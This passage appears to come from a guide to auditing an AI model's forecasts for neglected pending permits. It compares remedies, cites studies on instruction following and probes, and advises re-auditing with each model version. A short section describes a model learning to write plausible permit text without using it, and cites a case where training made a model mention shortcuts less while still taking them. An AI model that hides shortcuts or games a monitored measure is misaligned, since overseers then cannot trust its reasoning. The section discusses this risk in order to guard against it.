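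*Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (Islah, Abbes and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,423 problems that small models had failed. Retrying was enough for 43%. For 37%, retrying was unreliable and another intervention worked better, such as shifting the model's word choices towards those of an earlier version of itself. None of the interventions tested worked for the other 20%. The researchers credited the best of four interventions on each problem, so the 37% probably includes some lucky results.

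Studies differ on when a trace goes wrong, partly because they measure different things. Zhu and colleagues found that most errors began early, that 43.5% of failed traces contained only one invalid passage, and that some failures were recoverable from just before the error. Subhnil and colleagues found a late point of no return, at a median of 70% of the way through the trace for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. The two teams also used different models and problems. A model can make a mistake early and still have time to detect it, so a check near the end of a trace may be worth trying.

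Because rerunning takes a lot of compute, Subhnil and colleagues tested whether *probes*, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, could replace it. For the larger model, a probe trained to predict correctness rated 81% of the traces ruined by a single step as probably right, along with 47% of near misses. No single probe located the step that ruined a trace more accurately than a rule that picked a late step based on the trace's length. The office therefore can't yet rely on probes to choose which failures to investigate.

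### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A reminder in the prompt | Testing the wording | Too many "late" forecasts |
| A separate checklist step | A second run for each project | Empty answers to the checklist |
| More training examples | Data, computing and access to the model's weights | Unnoticed changes in other behaviour |
| Human review of relevant cases | Planners' time | Too much trust in forecasts nobody reviews |
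| A warning to users | Very little | Users ignore it |

A prompt change is the easiest remedy to try, but it should be specific. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 added instructions with a plain prompt on 100 forecasting questions. None clearly improved accuracy, although advice to start from how often similar events happen may have helped slightly. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, in which a forecaster updates an initial probability as evidence comes in, made forecasts worse. The four models tested are now old and were not reasoning models, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that sensible advice will help.

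The office also has to test the reminder inside the full prompt it uses every day. Jo found that when a short prompt included instructions to reason step by step, the model answered the car wash question correctly in all 20 trials. With the same instructions inside the 60-line prompt of an interview coaching product, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. The longer prompt also included an instruction to lead with specifics, which may have led the model to answer before reasoning. This was a small study of one question, but it shows that a remedy that works in a short prompt can fail in a longer one.

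Adding a reminder for every item on a 60-item reference list would probably fail. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), models followed a single instruction about 96% of the time. Given twenty, a Claude Sonnet model followed 60% of them, a Gemini model 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes the decline as well replicated, and *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) attributes much of it to conflicts between instructions. Considerations such as permits and soil conflict less than rules about format and length, so the decline might be smaller for them. The office can avoid most of the problem by having software add the permit reminder only to files with a pending permit. Having the model review its draft forecast against a checklist in a separate step also keeps the main prompt short.

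Extra training makes sense if the model doesn't know how permits delay projects, which the office can check by asking it directly. The training examples should include pending permits that caused no delay, or the model may learn to treat every pending permit as a reason to predict "late".

People can review forecasts without proof that neglect causes failure. In ordinary use, with one trace per project, the model would neglect the permit in about 300 of 500 relevant projects, and about 150 of those forecasts would be wrong. At 20 minutes each, checking all 300 would take a planner 100 hours. A warning that the model often overlooks permits takes almost no effort to add, but it leaves the checking to users, who may not do it.

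### Checking for new neglect

Reminding the model about permits may make it overlook something else. The office should run the new prompt on all 2,000 projects and remeasure every item on the reference list. If the share of traces that consider contaminated soil falls among projects where soil matters, the reminder may have replaced one blind spot with another.

The failure rate on projects without a pending permit matters just as much. A perfect reminder would prevent 175 failures among the 2,500 relevant traces. But adding it to every prompt would cause 225 new failures if the failure rate on the 1,500 projects without a pending permit rose from 26% to 29%.

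An overall score can also hide where a change came from. With the instruction to list conditions, Llama 4 Scout's score on an earlier benchmark by Li and colleagues rose from 51.2% to 57.8%. All of the gain came from questions in which the hidden requirement had been removed, while accuracy on questions where it applied fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The office should separately report how many forecasts changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and compare both counts with the changes from rerunning the old prompt.

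### Keeping the audit's measure out of training

Once the office can measure how often traces consider permits, a developer might want to reward the model for considering them. This could ruin the measure, because the model might learn to add a convincing paragraph about permits that has no effect on its forecast. Google's Gemini 4 Argon report describes a small run in which training pressure on the reasoning similarly made the model write less about shortcuts, but it did not take fewer of them.

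Training should reward accurate forecasts and leave the traces unscored. Choosing between prompts or model versions by their coverage scores creates a weaker form of the pressure that scoring traces in training would, because the office may end up selecting whichever mentions permits most often. The office should choose by the failure rate on held-out projects and use coverage only to understand the result.

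### Repeating the audit for each model version

A new model version may fix a blind spot, keep it or create another. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 correctly handled 53% of requests with a missing prerequisite, compared with 37% for GPT-5.4. On requests that violated the order of events or the limits of the body, the two versions scored 43% and 42% respectively. An auditor would have learned little about either kind of error from an improvement in the overall score.

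Remedies can also become outdated. With Jo's short prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 85% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 was right 100% of the time. When the office updates its model, it should test the new version with and without the permit reminder, because the reminder may only make a model that already considers permits too pessimistic.
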